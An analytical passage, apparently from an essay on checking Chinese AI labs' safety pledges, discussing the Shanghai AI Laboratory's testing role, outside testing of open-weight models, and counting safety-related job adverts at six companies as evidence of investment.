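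There are signs of change. China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke about AI safety at the conference, and a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies now studies risks beyond forbidden content. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, probably the network's most capable technical member, trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform for testing other developers' models. Yet Graylin and colleagues see little public evidence that the laboratory can insist on testing a company's model before release, or that its results affect whether regulators approve the model.

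Open release partly makes up for this. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and measure how readily it helps with a cyberattack, without asking Zhipu for access. Outsiders can check the safeguards in a Chinese open model more thoroughly than those in a closed American one, though only once it is too late to stop the release. They still can't see how many people or chips the company devoted to making the model safe.

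The most informative pledges to check are those that Chinese law doesn't already enforce. One example would be publishing test results before each release that show whether the model helps with biological weapons or tries to escape human control. If one of the seventeen signers did this regularly, it would be doing more than the law requires.

### Job adverts as evidence

Job adverts are one of the few regular records of what a company wants to do when budgets are secret and leaks are rare, because the company has to describe the work to attract suitable people. On 23 June 2026, Wu and colleagues took a snapshot of 1,604 postings from Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu for a study published with Epoch AI.

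The method seems to work for commercial strategy, where the researchers could check some of the adverts against published accounts. Most of Zhipu's customer-acquisition openings were in sales to businesses, and 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own equipment. MiniMax, which was hiring in cities from San Francisco to Madrid, earned 73% of its revenue abroad, compared with 9.8% for Zhipu.

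Their published table covers eight kinds of work, including coding, robotics, role-play and voice. It has no row for safety, and the article doesn't give a separate count of safety jobs. The researchers were looking for product and research strategies, so the six companies may still have had safety vacancies.

Someone could add the missing row, but the hardest part would be deciding which jobs to count, because a search for *anquan* would also return jobs in content moderation and network security. A stricter rule would count only jobs mainly concerned with interpretability, alignment or tests for dangerous capabilities. Two people should apply the rule separately, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments, and then divide the count by the company's total number of technical vacancies. DeepSeek has only 47 postings, so one extra safety job would move its share by about two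 percentage points, and small changes in that share would not be informative.

Adverts also show only whom a company hopes to hire, and a lab can move existing researchers into safety work without advertising. Chinese labs recruit many beginners. Their adverts ask for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American labs, and nearly 20% of their engineering vacancies are for students and recent graduates. Some of those recruits may later join a safety team that no advert mentioned.

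The June snapshot was taken 18 days before Tang's letter, so it provides a starting point for Zhipu. If it contained two interpretability jobs and a count in June 2027 also found two, an investment of ten billion yuan would be very hard to believe, unless nearly all of it was going on chips. If the 2027 count found forty, that would suggest Tang had meant at least part of what he wrote, though the salaries would still be a small fraction of the ten billion.
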